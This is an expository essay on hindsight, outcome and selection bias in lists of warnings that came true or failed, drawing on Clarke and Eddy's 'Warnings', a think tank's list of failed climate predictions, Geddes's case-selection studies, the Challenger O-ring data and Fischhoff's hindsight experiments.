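# Hindsight and selection bias in lists of vindicated warnings

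## Lists of warnings that came true, and what they leave out

A vindicated warning is one whose predicted harm later occurred. People who want the public to take a new danger seriously often list such warnings, such as an engineer's warning about a levee that failed after officials did nothing. People who doubt the danger respond with lists of false alarms, such as predicted famines that never came. Both kinds of list appear in debates about climate, finance, war and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Compilers nearly always choose the cases after learning how they ended. Every entry in such a list can be accurate without the list showing how often warnings of that kind turn out to be right.

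The model for the first kind of list is Cassandra, a princess of Troy in Greek myth. Apollo let her foresee disasters but cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She predicted that Troy would fall, the Trojans ridiculed her, and the city fell. Unlike the Trojans, anyone who hears the story knows from the start that she is right. The usual telling also includes no other prophets whose warnings proved false.

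### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard A. Clarke and R. P. Eddy looked for real Cassandras, people whose accurate warnings were not believed. Both had worked on the US National Security Council, and Clarke was one of the officials most worried about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The first half of their book covers seven past disasters. A CIA officer expected Iraq to invade Kuwait in 1990. Ivor van Heerden, deputy director of Louisiana State University's Hurricane Center, modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded, before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, that the levees could not withstand such a storm. A Japanese seismologist warned that a tsunami could wreck the Fukushima nuclear plant, as one did in 2011. Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, predicted that a new terrorist group would seize territory there and in Iraq, and Islamic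 State later did so. Harry Markopolos went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, six times with evidence that Bernie Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. The other two cases are a West Virginia mine disaster and the 2008 recession. For the recession, the book's example of someone who gave warning is Meredith Whitney, an analyst who saw trouble coming at the bank Citigroup. The second half covers seven warnings that were still unresolved in 2017, including one about AI.

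Clarke said in a talk for Big Think that a great disaster was usually followed by an investigation, which "almost always revealed that there was some person" who had said the disaster would happen. The search therefore started with disasters and worked back to the people who had predicted them. Others besides Clarke and Eddy have worked this way. *The Myths We Live (And Die) By* (2015), by Burton and Grow Sun, introduces a scholarly volume that takes Cassandra as the archetype of people who warn of "altogether foreseeable" disasters. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of early warnings that governments neglected.

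Clarke and Eddy write that "at any given time there is a plethora of predictions of doom", and they think people are right to ignore most of them. They add that people sometimes heed warnings that prove false. But in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), the reviewer, a professional investor, found that the book discusses failed warnings only briefly, such as the "population bomb" (mass famine from the 1970s on) and Y2K (the fear that computers would break down at the turn of the year 2000). The reviewer was also unimpressed by the Citigroup story. Thousands of people of similar competence announce that something is wrong with some company, and the reviewer ignores most of them because the prescient warnings and the mistaken ones look too much alike.

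Clarke and Eddy use their seven cases to derive the "Cassandra coefficient", a scoring guide that groups 24 factors into four parts: the warning, the decision-makers who would have to act on it, the person who gives it, and the critics who reject it. The user rates each part high, medium, low or absent, as Joshua Sinai explained in a review for The Washington Times (2017). For the warning, the user asks whether the predicted event would be the first of its kind and whether it is too complex for the people in charge to understand. The factors for decision-makers include diffuse responsibility and a prior agenda that the warning would upset. The person giving the warning should be a recognised expert who works from data and feels a personal duty to speak up. For the critics, the user asks whether they find fault with the data or dismiss the warning out of hand. Larry Garber (2017), in a review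 for the journal *PRISM*, noted that Clarke and Eddy offer no formula and rely on the analyst's subjective judgment.

Clarke hopes this template will let people "begin to tell who's right and who's Chicken Little", but it conflates whether a warning is true with why it is ignored. Several of the factors explain only why an audience would ignore a warning, and a distracted president ignores true and false ones alike. The personal traits might bear on truth, but Clarke and Eddy took them from people they already knew to be right. To find out whether expertise and persistence distinguish true warnings from false ones, they would also have had to score people who were wrong. They could then have estimated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If nine in ten accurate warners and nine in ten mistaken ones are data-driven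 experts, the ratio is one and the trait does not help tell them apart.

Bayesian Investor applied the coefficient to Madoff, one of the cases it was based on, and scored the warning low, the decision-makers moderate, the Cassandra high and the critics low. Those scores would have given the warnings about Madoff a somewhat low priority. They are one reviewer's scores, and the reviewer expected the authors to dispute some of them. But if informed readers can disagree that much about a case whose outcome they know, the coefficient will not settle much about one whose outcome is still unknown.

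### A list of the opposite kind

In September 2019, in the week of a global climate strike, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in the United States, published *Wrong Again* (2019), a collection of failed environmental predictions. Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled it from press reports going back to the 1960s. It contained 30 predictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019). One, from 1967, was of "dire famine by 1975". Others were that everyone would vanish in a cloud of blue steam by 1989, that the Maldives would be under water by 2018, and, from Al Gore, that the Arctic would be ice-free by 2013. Ebell and Milloy wrote that none of the apocalyptic predictions whose dates had passed had come true. Two days later, in the Washington Examiner's *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* (2019), Ebell asked whether,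 after 50 years of such mistakes, there was any reason to believe the current warnings about global warming.

Ebell and Milloy used the same method as Clarke and Eddy, but collected predictions that failed instead of warnings that came true. Their stated rule was to collect "notably wild predictions from notable people in government and science". Their list therefore excluded predictions that came true and was unlikely to include sober ones that failed. Many of the clippings came from an earlier collector, Tony Heller, and admirers have since added more failed predictions. A writer at National Review, for example, had "another to toss on the pile", a scenario from a 2002 book in which harvests were ruined in 2010 and 2011.

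People who sample the same field by a different rule can get very different results. Several of the clippings announce a new ice age, but Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, cites a review of the climate literature from 1965 to 1979 by Peterson and colleagues (2008), in which most studies projected warming. Fox News (2020) reported a study of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten closely matched the temperatures that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the actual carbon dioxide levels and other drivers and those the modellers had assumed. These models forecast temperature, so their success does not make the clippings about drowned islands correct. But two people would apply the clippings' standard of "notably wild" differently, while the researchers had something much closer to a sampling frame, meaning the full set of cases from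 which someone draws a sample, fixed by a stated rule.

The NASA scientist James Hansen appears in lists of both vindicated and failed predictions. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article for The Pennsylvania Gazette, Clarke says that Hansen told Congress in 1988 that human action was changing the climate, and that events proved him right. Ebell and Milloy say that in the same year Hansen forecast regional droughts for the 1990s that never came. These entries could both be correct, since they concern different predictions, and each compiler chose the ones from Hansen's long career that suited the list.

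### The four cells

The gap in both lists is easiest to see in a table. The table sorts every harm that could have occurred in a given field and period by whether anyone warned of it and whether it happened.

| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | A. Vindicated warnings. *Warnings* samples this cell. | B. False alarms, along with harms that people averted. The 2019 list samples this cell. |
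| **No one warned** | C. Disasters that nobody foresaw. Neither list samples this cell. | D. Nothing feared and nothing happened. Neither list samples this cell. |

The table gives two fractions that people often confuse. The share forewarned, A/(A + C), is the fraction of all disasters that someone had warned of. The share borne out, A/(A + B), is the fraction of all warnings that came true. Clarke's claim that investigations almost always find an expert who foresaw the disaster is about the share forewarned, but an official assessing a new warning needs the share borne out.

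The share of disasters that someone warned of can be much higher than the share of warnings that came true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country suffers 20 disasters in a decade and that someone had warned of 18 of them, but that people warned of 900 harms in all over those years. Then 90 per cent of the disasters were forewarned, but only 2 per cent of the harms people warned of occurred. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader who commented on Clarke's Pennsylvania Gazette article, pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city on the planet, forecast an extreme economic downturn in each, and be right in a few of them.

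The bottom row matters as well, because an investigator has to compare the two rows to learn whether harm is more likely after a warning than without one. Cell D is hard to count, because nobody records disasters that no one feared and that never happened, and their number depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities.

Even the line between A and C depends on how precise a warning must be. Clarke writes that before September 11 he and others had "strategic warning" of al-Qaeda, since they knew what it intended, but lacked "tactical warning" of when, where and how it would strike. The attacks belong in cell A if strategic warning is enough, and in cell C if tactical warning is required.

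Someone also has to decide which warnings belong in the table. The past cases used for comparison with a new case are called its reference class. The writer at National Review grouped climate predictions with Y2K, the Mayan calendar and the preacher Pat Robertson's forecast that the world would end in 1982. Only a small share of the warnings in a class that wide will come true, whatever the merits of the climate science.

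### Averted harms and unresolved warnings

Cell B contains both false alarms and averted harms, which are easy to confuse because the predicted harm did not occur in either case. In a false alarm, later evidence indicates that the harm would not have occurred even without precautions. In an averted harm, it did not occur because people acted on the warning. The 2019 list includes a 1974 report that ozone depletion was a "great peril to life", with the comment that no such peril has appeared. In the intervening years, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Ebell and Milloy do not try to show that little harm would have followed if governments had done nothing, which they would need to do to count the warning as a false alarm.

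They also list a 1980 headline about acid rain killing life in lakes, and set it against a 1990 press report on a US government study that found no environmental crisis. This comparison is at least an argument about the evidence, but it does not separate what the early warnings got wrong from what pollution controls fixed. *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"*, by the University of Sheffield's Green Watch team, treats ozone and acid rain as successes that opponents of climate policy now misrepresent as hoaxes.

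The table has no category for unresolved warnings, whose deadline has not passed or whose truth is still in dispute. A 1972 forecast on the list predicted an ice age by 2070, and one from 2004 predicted a Siberian climate in Britain by 2020. Neither date had come when the list appeared. Ebell and Milloy limited their claim to predictions already due, yet they listed these two as failures as well. Hardly anyone now expects an ice age by 2070, so judging that forecast early does little harm, but a compiler who judges cases early will tend to judge them in whichever way suits the list. The Y2K warning is still in dispute because programmers repaired a great deal of code before the date, and people disagree about how much would otherwise have broken.

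### Four different errors

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable than it was, once one knows the outcome. A reader who knows that New Orleans flooded will see van Heerden's storm models as a clear warning, but a state official who had the same models in 2004 did not know which year's storm, if any, would confirm them.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Suppose two mayors receive the same forecast, a one in ten chance of flooding, and neither orders an evacuation. One town floods. A critic who blames that mayor and excuses the other shows outcome bias, even if the critic accepts that the chance was one in ten. Hindsight bias, by contrast, changes the critic's estimate of the odds.

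Selection on the outcome means choosing cases by how they ended, which leaves out the cases that ended differently. Intelligence studies has had this problem for decades. In *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, Proctor (2025) recounts Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph's complaint that the field's case studies focus on failures, especially Pearl Harbor and September 11, and give too little attention to successes. Students taught with those cases learn what happened before failures but cannot tell whether the same things happen before successes.

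Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted or that people remember. The other cases are lost before anyone compiles a list. If Gonzalez had really written all those blogs, only the ones for the stricken cities would still have readers a few years later. A careful researcher who studied every blog that people still read would find them remarkably accurate. Ebell and Milloy make a similar complaint, that failed predictions "are typically not revisited". The complaint is fair, but their own list includes only failures.

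Hindsight bias and outcome bias distort how people judge a single case, while selection and survivorship distort the set of cases they see. Someone who did not know the outcome of a case would be free of the first two biases. But even a reader who saw each of Clarke and Eddy's seven disasters as it looked beforehand could not learn from them what share of warnings come true. And even with a complete set of warnings, a careless reader could still think every disaster in it had been obvious.

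### How sound warnings get ignored

A list of ignored warnings that proved right is still a sensible place to start when studying why people ignore sound warnings. Clarke gave several reasons at an event that MIT News covered in *Why we should welcome warnings*. One is "first occurrence syndrome," in which people find it easier to imagine that the future will resemble the recent past. New Orleans, for example, had never flooded on the scale of Katrina. Decision-makers also ask which other experts agree, and the first person to see a danger can name few. At Equifax, a data scientist warned repeatedly that the firm was open to hackers, but several people shared responsibility for acting. Sometimes the audience dislikes the remedy, as it might a tax rise. Markopolos had trouble at the SEC because he presented a mathematical argument to lawyers.

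These obstacles have little to do with whether a warning is true, so an organisation that has them will dismiss real dangers along with imaginary ones. *Constructing Cassandra*, by Silberzahn & Jones, gives a related reason for studying people who warn in vain. In these cases somebody did imagine the danger, so the failure of imagination that officials like to blame after a surprise doesn't explain why the warning had no effect. Silberzahn and Jones think the reasons go well beyond psychology.

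Even here, a comparison with warnings that people heeded would help, and the Fukushima chapter of *Warnings* contains the start of one. Many people had argued that Japan's tsunami precautions overlooked evidence of a great wave in the year 869. At least one of them was listened to, and one nuclear site had adequate protection as a result. Bayesian Investor searched the chapter for why that warning succeeded and could find only that the person who gave it seemed more confident, or maybe louder, than the others.

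## What a hand-picked list can prove

If Clarke and Eddy had drawn their seven disaster warnings at random from a complete archive, and then found that all seven had come true, the result would be overwhelming evidence that expert warnings are reliable. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether 90 per cent of such warnings are sound or only 10 per cent. If 90 per cent are sound, the probability that all seven would come true is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If 10 per cent are sound, it is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4.8 million in favour of the higher figure.

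Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the odds held beforehand by the likelihood ratio. Someone who had put the odds at a thousand to one against the 90 per cent claim would now put them at nearly five thousand to one in its favour.

Now suppose the clerk was told to search an archive of 1,000 warnings for seven that came true. About 900 of them came true if most warnings are sound, and about 100 did if most are not. The clerk is almost certain to find seven either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the reader's odds don't change. This holds even if the seven cases are the same ones the blind draw produced and every detail is correct.

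Most real compilers work somewhere between these extremes, and the size of the archive then matters a good deal.

| Warnings available to search | Chance of finding seven that came true if 90% are sound | Chance if 10% are sound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.0000001 | 4.8 million |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.0024 | about 420 |
| 50 | nearly 1 | 0.23 | about 4 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.88 | about 1.1 |
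| 1,000 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 1 |

Seven vindicated warnings are impressive if experts in a field have issued only 20, however the compiler found them. With 100 warnings to pick from, finding seven is hardly impressive. Clarke and Eddy must have had many thousands, since they could choose from intelligence, finance, mining, seismology and several other fields over a quarter of a century.

The same arithmetic applies to the 30 failed predictions that Ebell and Milloy collected. A search through half a century of newspapers would be expected to turn up 30 failures whether or not 90 per cent of environmental warnings are sound. If 30 warnings drawn at random had all failed, that would all but rule out the 90 per cent claim.

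These calculations treat each warning as independent, which often overstates the strength of the evidence. If seven analysts predicted the same crash after reading the same figures, their warnings are closer to one case than to seven.

A reader can sometimes infer part of what the compiler left out. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* passes on a one-line summary of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on partisan evidence. The summary advises the listener to consider "what they could have told you but didn't". If a compiler promises every vindicated warning in an archive of 1,000 and lists seven, the reader learns that 0.7 per cent were borne out. Clarke and Eddy made no such promise, and a book has room for only so many chapters, so readers can't infer from their seven warnings that there were no others.

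Someone who reads only a list of seven warnings, knowing that somebody chose them, has to reason about how that person chose. Selection would not matter if the reader had all the data. Senn (2008) discusses a puzzle about this that the statistician Philip Dawid raised in 1994. A Bayesian bases conclusions on all the data, so the conclusion about any one quantity is the same whether the analyst picked it in advance or because the data made it look interesting. Similarly, a person who has read the whole archive can count the true warnings, whichever seven a colleague later singles out.

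### Forewarned disasters and borne-out warnings

Clarke started from disasters and searched backwards for warnings, which can at best measure the share of disasters that were preceded by warnings. To see how much this can differ from the share of warnings that come true, suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspected hazards become disasters. The figures are invented, but they cover all four combinations of warning or no warning and disaster or no disaster.

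| | Became a disaster | Proved harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | 19 | 294 | 313 |
| **No one warned** | 1 | 686 | 687 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An investigator who starts from the 20 disasters finds that someone had warned of 19 of them, or 95 per cent, and may well conclude that the official who received the warnings failed to listen. But the official had received 313 warnings, of which only those same 19, or 6 per cent, came true, and may well conclude that people who give warnings are nearly always wrong.

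Even so, the official would be foolish to ignore the warnings. Overall, a hazard on this list has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a disaster. The chance is 6 per cent if someone has warned of it and about one in 700 if nobody has. An official who acts on every warning will take precautions against 19 hazards that would become disasters and 294 that would not. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed disaster is compared with an unnecessary precaution.

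How much a warning should raise our estimate of the risk depends on how many harmless hazards also drew warnings, here 294. If people had warned of 95 per cent of the harmless hazards, the risk after a warning would still be 2 per cent. If they had warned of only ten harmless hazards, about 66 per cent of warnings would be borne out. The 19 vindicated warnings are the same in all three cases, so a book about them would be the same in each.

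Back pain is a real case in which the likelihood ratio seems to be close to 1. Doctors often blame it on a bulging disc because their patients' scans so often show one. *Thinking Clearly with Data* (Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler, 2021) compares two studies. In one, about two-thirds of back-pain sufferers whose doctors sent them for a scan had a bulging or herniated disc pressing on a nerve. In the other, about two-thirds of people without back pain also had a bulging or herniated disc. The studies did not measure quite the same thing, so the match is rough. But doctors seldom scan people who feel well, for much the same reason that commissions of inquiry seldom study dams that held.

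Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler make the same objection to work on early signs of financial crises. After 2008, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied eight centuries of crises and found that a few conditions, including large current account deficits, asset bubbles and heavy borrowing, nearly always came first. The United States had the same signs in the late 1990s, but no financial crisis followed when the dot-com bubble burst, even though shareholders lost about $5 trillion. One such episode does not make the signs useless, but to learn how useful they are, someone would have to count the years in which they were present and no crisis came.

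### Labour repression and economic growth

Scholars of comparative politics who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown so fast once usually studied only the striking cases, namely Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government had tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth. Several scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and they offered plausible reasons, such as that it attracts foreign investors or keeps costs low in export industries.

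Barbara Geddes checked this against the rest of the developing world in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She scored each country from 1, where unions were free and strikes legal and fairly common, to 4, where the state banned or wholly controlled unions, or where workers faced severe violence. She compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. She left out Communist states, because the theory applied only to capitalist and mixed economies. She also left out rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars, where other forces were likely to have a large effect on growth.

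The relationship vanished, with differences in repression accounting for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth. More repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, not faster. When Geddes kept only countries at least as developed as South Korea, the figure fell to 1 per cent. Many governments of slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as hard, but studies of economic success had left those countries out.

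Her result for East Asia is more troubling, because researchers could have chosen a biased sample there without looking at growth rates. Among the East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. A specialist who studied only that region would have found strong support for the theory. But East Asian economies grew by 5.2 per cent a year on average, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region nearly amounted to choosing countries for their high growth. A compiler who takes warnings from the files of public inquiries has the same problem, even if they ignore how each case ended, because governments hold inquiries after disasters.

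Geddes showed that the five famous cases gave no reason to believe the theory. She did not claim to have refuted it. Her scores were rough, and comparing two variables cannot rule out an effect that a third factor hides.

Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's account of social revolutions, which Skocpol had built mainly on France, Russia and China. In that account, pressure from foreign powers sets off the crisis in countries with certain kinds of landed class and village. Among Latin American countries that met those conditions, Geddes found eight defeats in war that had cost them territory or brought an invasion. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within 20 years. So although nearly every revolution had a foreign threat behind it in Skocpol's terms, most of the threats in Geddes's sample did not lead to revolution. The share of events that were forewarned can differ from the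 share of warnings that were borne out in the same way.

A study's end date can also bias it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from the history of Chile that inflation tends to end on its own as rival groups learn that their struggle is futile. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. The low figures reflected one conservative government's stabilisation programme. Anyone who scores a warning also has to choose an end date, and a critic who can choose it freely can often make a correct warning look like a false alarm by stopping before the disaster.

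### The flights missing from the *Challenger* plot

In these examples, selection made a weak claim look strong. It can also make a sound warning look weak, as it did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets, keeping hot gas from escaping. On the evening of January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 31°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA asked Thiokol to reconsider, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the launch went ahead. A joint leaked, the shuttle broke up less than two minutes into the flight, and all seven crew members died.

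On several shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had scorched or eroded the O-rings or leaked past them. The people discussing the Challenger launch looked at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no pattern, since they ranged from 53°F to 75°F with damage at both ends. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, faulted this comparison for leaving out the flights without damage. When all the flights are counted, O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

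All 17 undamaged flights had been warm, while the seven damaged flights split four to three between cold and warm, which on its own looks like chance. If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about one in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew its line between cold and warm after seeing the data, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation with a fairer line.

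In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley worked out what NASA could have learned from a proper analysis the night before the launch. According to their introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger* for University of Waterloo students, people had left the undamaged flights off the plot because they thought those flights were irrelevant to the effect of temperature. The remaining points formed a rough U. Dalal and his colleagues fitted a model to all 23 earlier flights for which they had data and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and would have fallen to about 2 per cent if NASA had waited until the temperature reached 60°F.

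No shuttle had launched at a temperature near 31°F, so all such estimates extend a curve well past the data. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) contains a similar model, which gives a 95 per cent chance that the main O-ring in any one joint would erode at that temperature. With the margin of error, that chance could be anywhere from about 50 to 100 per cent. O-rings also eroded much more often than they failed. The full data gave good reason to expect trouble, but only a rough idea of how much.

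Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, blamed the engineers for not drawing the complete graph. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch, reply that the engineers did not have the launch temperatures for all the flights, though they had tried to get them. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the point is factual. It matters for deciding who was at fault, though the same evidence was missing either way.

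Their article also explains why one warm flight weakened the engineers' case so much. Blow-by had occurred at 53°F and again at 75°F, but it was much worse on the cold flight. The grease behind the seals was black over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees after that flight, and light grey over 30 to 40 degrees after the warm one. A count of incidents leaves out this difference, so the two flights appear to cancel out. A count of hits and misses similarly leaves out what was right in a warning that got the danger right but the date wrong.

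The engineers had evidence that did not depend on which flights were chosen. In early 1985 one of them, Arnie Thompson, squeezed an O-ring between two plates at a fixed temperature, then drew the plates apart and timed how long the rubber took to spring back. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But the seals held in ground firings of whole motors at 47°F to 50°F, so the engineers had a physical reason to expect that cold would make seal failure more likely, but no proof.

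Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler criticise the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster, which now appears in many accounts of ignored warnings. The commission established that engineers had raised a valid concern and that managers had dismissed it. To show that this was a bad way to run a space programme, the commission also needed to ask how often engineers raised valid concerns before flights that went well. If nearly every launch had a serious objection against it, managers could not have used objections to decide which launch to stop.

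According to the commission's own report, the manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches in July 1985, after a main O-ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal during a flight. He then waived it for each of the next six flights, which all returned safely, and for *Challenger*. This one-in-seven failure rate doesn't measure how good the engineers' advice was the night before the *Challenger* launch, because the constraint concerned a different joint from the one that failed and none of the six safe flights took off in such cold. But the six safe flights help explain why managers had grown used to overriding that kind of objection.

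### What true cases can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Harry Markopolos's six visits to the SEC refute the idea that regulators always act on good evidence of fraud. After Katrina, no official could honestly say that nobody had foreseen the flood. Likewise, one false alarm, such as the old panic over coffee that the blogger Scott Alexander discusses in an essay on AI risk, refutes the claim that every alarm is right. But hardly anyone believes that. The serious disagreement is over whether warnings of a certain kind are often or rarely right, and a few cases from a large archive are compatible with both views.

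True cases are more useful for finding out how things happen. After criticizing three influential studies for choosing cases by outcome, Geddes called such studies "ideal for digging into the details". They suggest causes that nobody had thought of, which other researchers can then test on cases chosen another way. Markopolos's trouble with an agency full of lawyers, for example, is one man's experience, but it suggests that the SEC may have been slower to act on mathematical evidence than on documents or witnesses, which an investigator could check.

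*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies in political science, maintains that selection bias should worry even researchers who want to explain only a single case, though some of them think a biased sample doesn't concern them. For example, investigators who study only a disaster will find confused memos and tired staff, and will be tempted to blame both. To judge whether tiredness contributed to the accident, they also need to know whether the staff were just as tired on days when nothing went wrong.

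A selected list can also shift readers' beliefs if they already know about the cases it leaves out. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler consider this defence on behalf of Malcolm Gladwell, who argued from the lives of high achievers that mastery takes about 10,000 hours of practice. If everyone knew that ordinary people practise far less, Gladwell's examples would be informative even without a comparison group. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler doubt that ordinary people do practise far less, since most people have put 10,000 hours into something, and one of the two has played golf for that long without reaching Tiger Woods's level. The defence could work better for warnings. If the SEC's files showed that hardly any mistaken informants come back with new evidence five times, Markopolos's persistence would be some evidence that he was right. Clarke and Eddy give no such figure, and few of their readers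 are likely to know one.

### Warnings of human extinction

A list of vindicated warnings can never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would be left to record it. Every extinction prediction that people can look back on has therefore failed or is still open, and this would be true whether the danger had been large or negligible.

Even a complete archive of warnings would not remove the bias. Waldner and Smith make the corresponding point about countries in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*. A study that covers every existing country still omits states that have ceased to exist. If the factor under study helped destroy some of those states, the survivors give a biased picture of its effects. In the case of human extinction, there is only one population, and people can study it only while it survives.

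Sceptics often say that prophets of doom have always been wrong. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post defending people who worry about extinction from AI, accepts this as a valid argument from experience but calls it weak, partly because of survivorship bias. How weak it is depends on whether people may treat their own survival as evidence, which is still disputed.

Suppose there have been ten independent warnings of extinction, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right. The probability that humanity survives all ten is 0.35. If each warning had only a 0.1 per cent chance of being right, that probability would be 0.99. In either case, survivors looking back would see ten failed warnings. On one view, the record is therefore not evidence for either estimate over the other, because nobody could have seen a different record. On that view the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for a list from a large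 archive.

On the opposing view, survival is evidence like any other. The forum discussion *If you flip a coin and it comes up heads* grew out of a debate about whether living through the Cold War is evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. One contributor points out that even a single toss should change a person's mind about a coin. If every degree of bias seemed equally likely beforehand, one head raises the probability that the coin favours heads from one half to three quarters. One could object that people who toss coins are still there when the coin comes up tails. Philosophers discuss a closer case, in which a prisoner faces fifty marksmen and finds himself alive after they fire. He would be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed that they hit him.

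The prisoner's reasoning is hard to fault, so the survivorship reply probably does not cancel the sceptic's argument. But even if survival counts in full, ten failed warnings are weak evidence. The likelihood ratio between a one-in-a-thousand risk and a 10 per cent risk is 0.99 divided by 0.35, which is less than 3. With a hundred independent warnings it would be about 34,000, and the sceptic would have a strong case. The argument's strength therefore depends on how many past warnings were independent and of the same kind as the new one. To reach a hundred, a sceptic would probably have to include many preachers who took a date from scripture, and their failures are little evidence against a warning based on a physicist's calculation.

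NASA's managers made a milder version of this mistake with the O-rings, although they would have lived to see a disaster. They treated each safe return as a sign that erosion was tolerable. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared this to "a kind of Russian roulette". If every launch had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38 per cent. The condition of the O-rings was better evidence of the risk than the record of safe flights.

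The survivorship argument also applies to fewer failed predictions than people who use it sometimes suppose. It does not cover warnings of disasters that would leave witnesses, such as a famine that kills a tenth of humanity, so failed predictions of that size still count against the people and methods behind them. Many dangers that could cause human extinction would also cause smaller harms first. Small asteroids, for example, strike the Earth far more often than large ones, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large one partly from craters and near passes. If a theory predicts smaller harms before the largest one and they do not appear on time, their absence is evidence against the theory that survivorship does not explain away. The argument also gives no positive support to any warning, since people can use it equally well to defend any prediction of extinction, however weak the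 evidence.

*Memetic Judo #1* also includes a short list, by Will Petillo, of doomsday warnings that had many scientists behind them. Petillo counts the fear of overpopulation as false, and ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have at least partly averted. Petillo says that the list comes from memory and that some of the judgments are subjective. Memory is a poor source for such a list, because warnings that led to treaties are much easier to recall than ones that scientists quietly dropped. None of the four could count as a vindicated warning of extinction. Counting ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war as averted harms would require evidence of what would have happened without the precautions. That evidence is much easier to get for ozone, where chemists could measure the reactions, than for nuclear war.

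## Experiments on judging a warning after the outcome is known

Even a reader with the complete archive of warnings would know how each one ended. Psychologists have studied the effect of that knowledge by giving people the same account of a situation and telling only some of them what happened next. If the groups' judgments then differ by more than chance would allow, knowing the outcome must have caused the difference.

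### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known of these experiments for his doctorate in Jerusalem and published them in 1975. A medical journal later reprinted the paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). His participants, all students, read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. British commanders had trouble finding them, and the officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients.

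Fischhoff randomly divided the readers of each passage into five groups, usually of about 20. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, in light of the passage. The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha war, which the British won.

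| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one the students who had read an outcome rated it as more probable. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of the estimates gave the reported outcome a probability of 100 per cent. Few students therefore thought the outcome had been inevitable.

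A higher estimate may be reasonable. As Fischhoff acknowledges, someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare, and a war that happened once has no agreed probability to check the estimate against. His second experiment largely avoids this problem. He gave 80 other students an outcome for each passage and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Accurate answers would match the estimates of students who really hadn't known. The 80 students overshot those estimates by an average of 9.2 points, which was not significantly better than the 10.8 points in the first experiment.

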